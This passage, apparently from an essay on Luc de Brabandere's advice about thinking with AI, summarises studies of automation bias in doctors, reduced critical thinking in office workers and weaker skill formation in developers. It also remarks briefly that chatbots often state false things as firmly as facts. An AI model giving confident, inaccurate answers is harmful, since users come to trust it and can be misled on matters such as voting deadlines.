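Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested something close to this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a twenty-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual medical sources. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%.

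The sample was small, and the doctors had no patients waiting. Both groups saw AI advice, so the experiment measures the harm done by bad advice, not whether AI helps doctors overall. There was also no untrained group, so the course may have prevented further errors. Still, these were qualified doctors who had studied this very problem, and bad advice still led to errors. A bank officer with two minutes to review an AI's advice would probably not do better.

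In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. The participants said they had thought critically in about three-fifths of them. They reported less critical thinking when they had more trust in the AI, and more critical thinking when they were confident in their own ability to do the task. They also said their work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their own work.

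These are people's own reports, and they can't show that trusting AI made people think less. Some of the tasks may have needed no thought. Still, the pattern is awkward for de Brabandere's advice that people should think more because of AI. The advice may be right, but the people who rely on AI most confidently say they think less.

Handing a mental task to a tool, known as cognitive offloading, can also weaken the knowledge a person needs to check the work later. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers, mostly junior, complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a later quiz, taken without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

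Developers who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. That is encouraging for de Brabandere, because the first group used the machine to think more. But the developers chose their own way of working, so those who did better may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last for months.

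Someone could test his advice by teaching half of a group of managers his three kinds of thinking, then giving the whole group AI-written business plans with planted errors. If the trained managers caught no more errors than the others, companies would do better to spend the training money on a second reader.

### Why checking still matters

All this matters more because chatbots make mistakes fairly often and can state something false as firmly as a fact, as Moffatt found out.

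Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 24 and declines to answer the other 16. The user sees 84 answers and may not be able to tell from their tone which 24 are false.

Citizens face the same problem with simpler questions, such as when to register to vote. If a chatbot gave the right date nine times out of ten, people would come to trust it, but a single wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. People can answer most such questions in a minute on an election office's website.

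De Brabandere did not write the questions below, but each follows from something he has said. A manager could ask an AI system these questions before acting on its answer. The manager should also ask the most important ones of the people who supply and use the system, because its answers to them may also be guesses.

- What do the words in the request mean? De Brabandere likes to ask "how much is much?", and a system asked for the best supplier has to decide whether that means the cheapest or the most reliable.
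- What does the answer leave out, and who decided that? This is Magritte's pipe applied to software.
- Which statements come from a source that somebody can open, and which are guesses?
- How else could one describe the problem, and would the recommendation change?
- What will the company do if the answer turns out to be wrong? He prefers preparation to prediction.
- Who will sign the decision, and what can that person check before signing?
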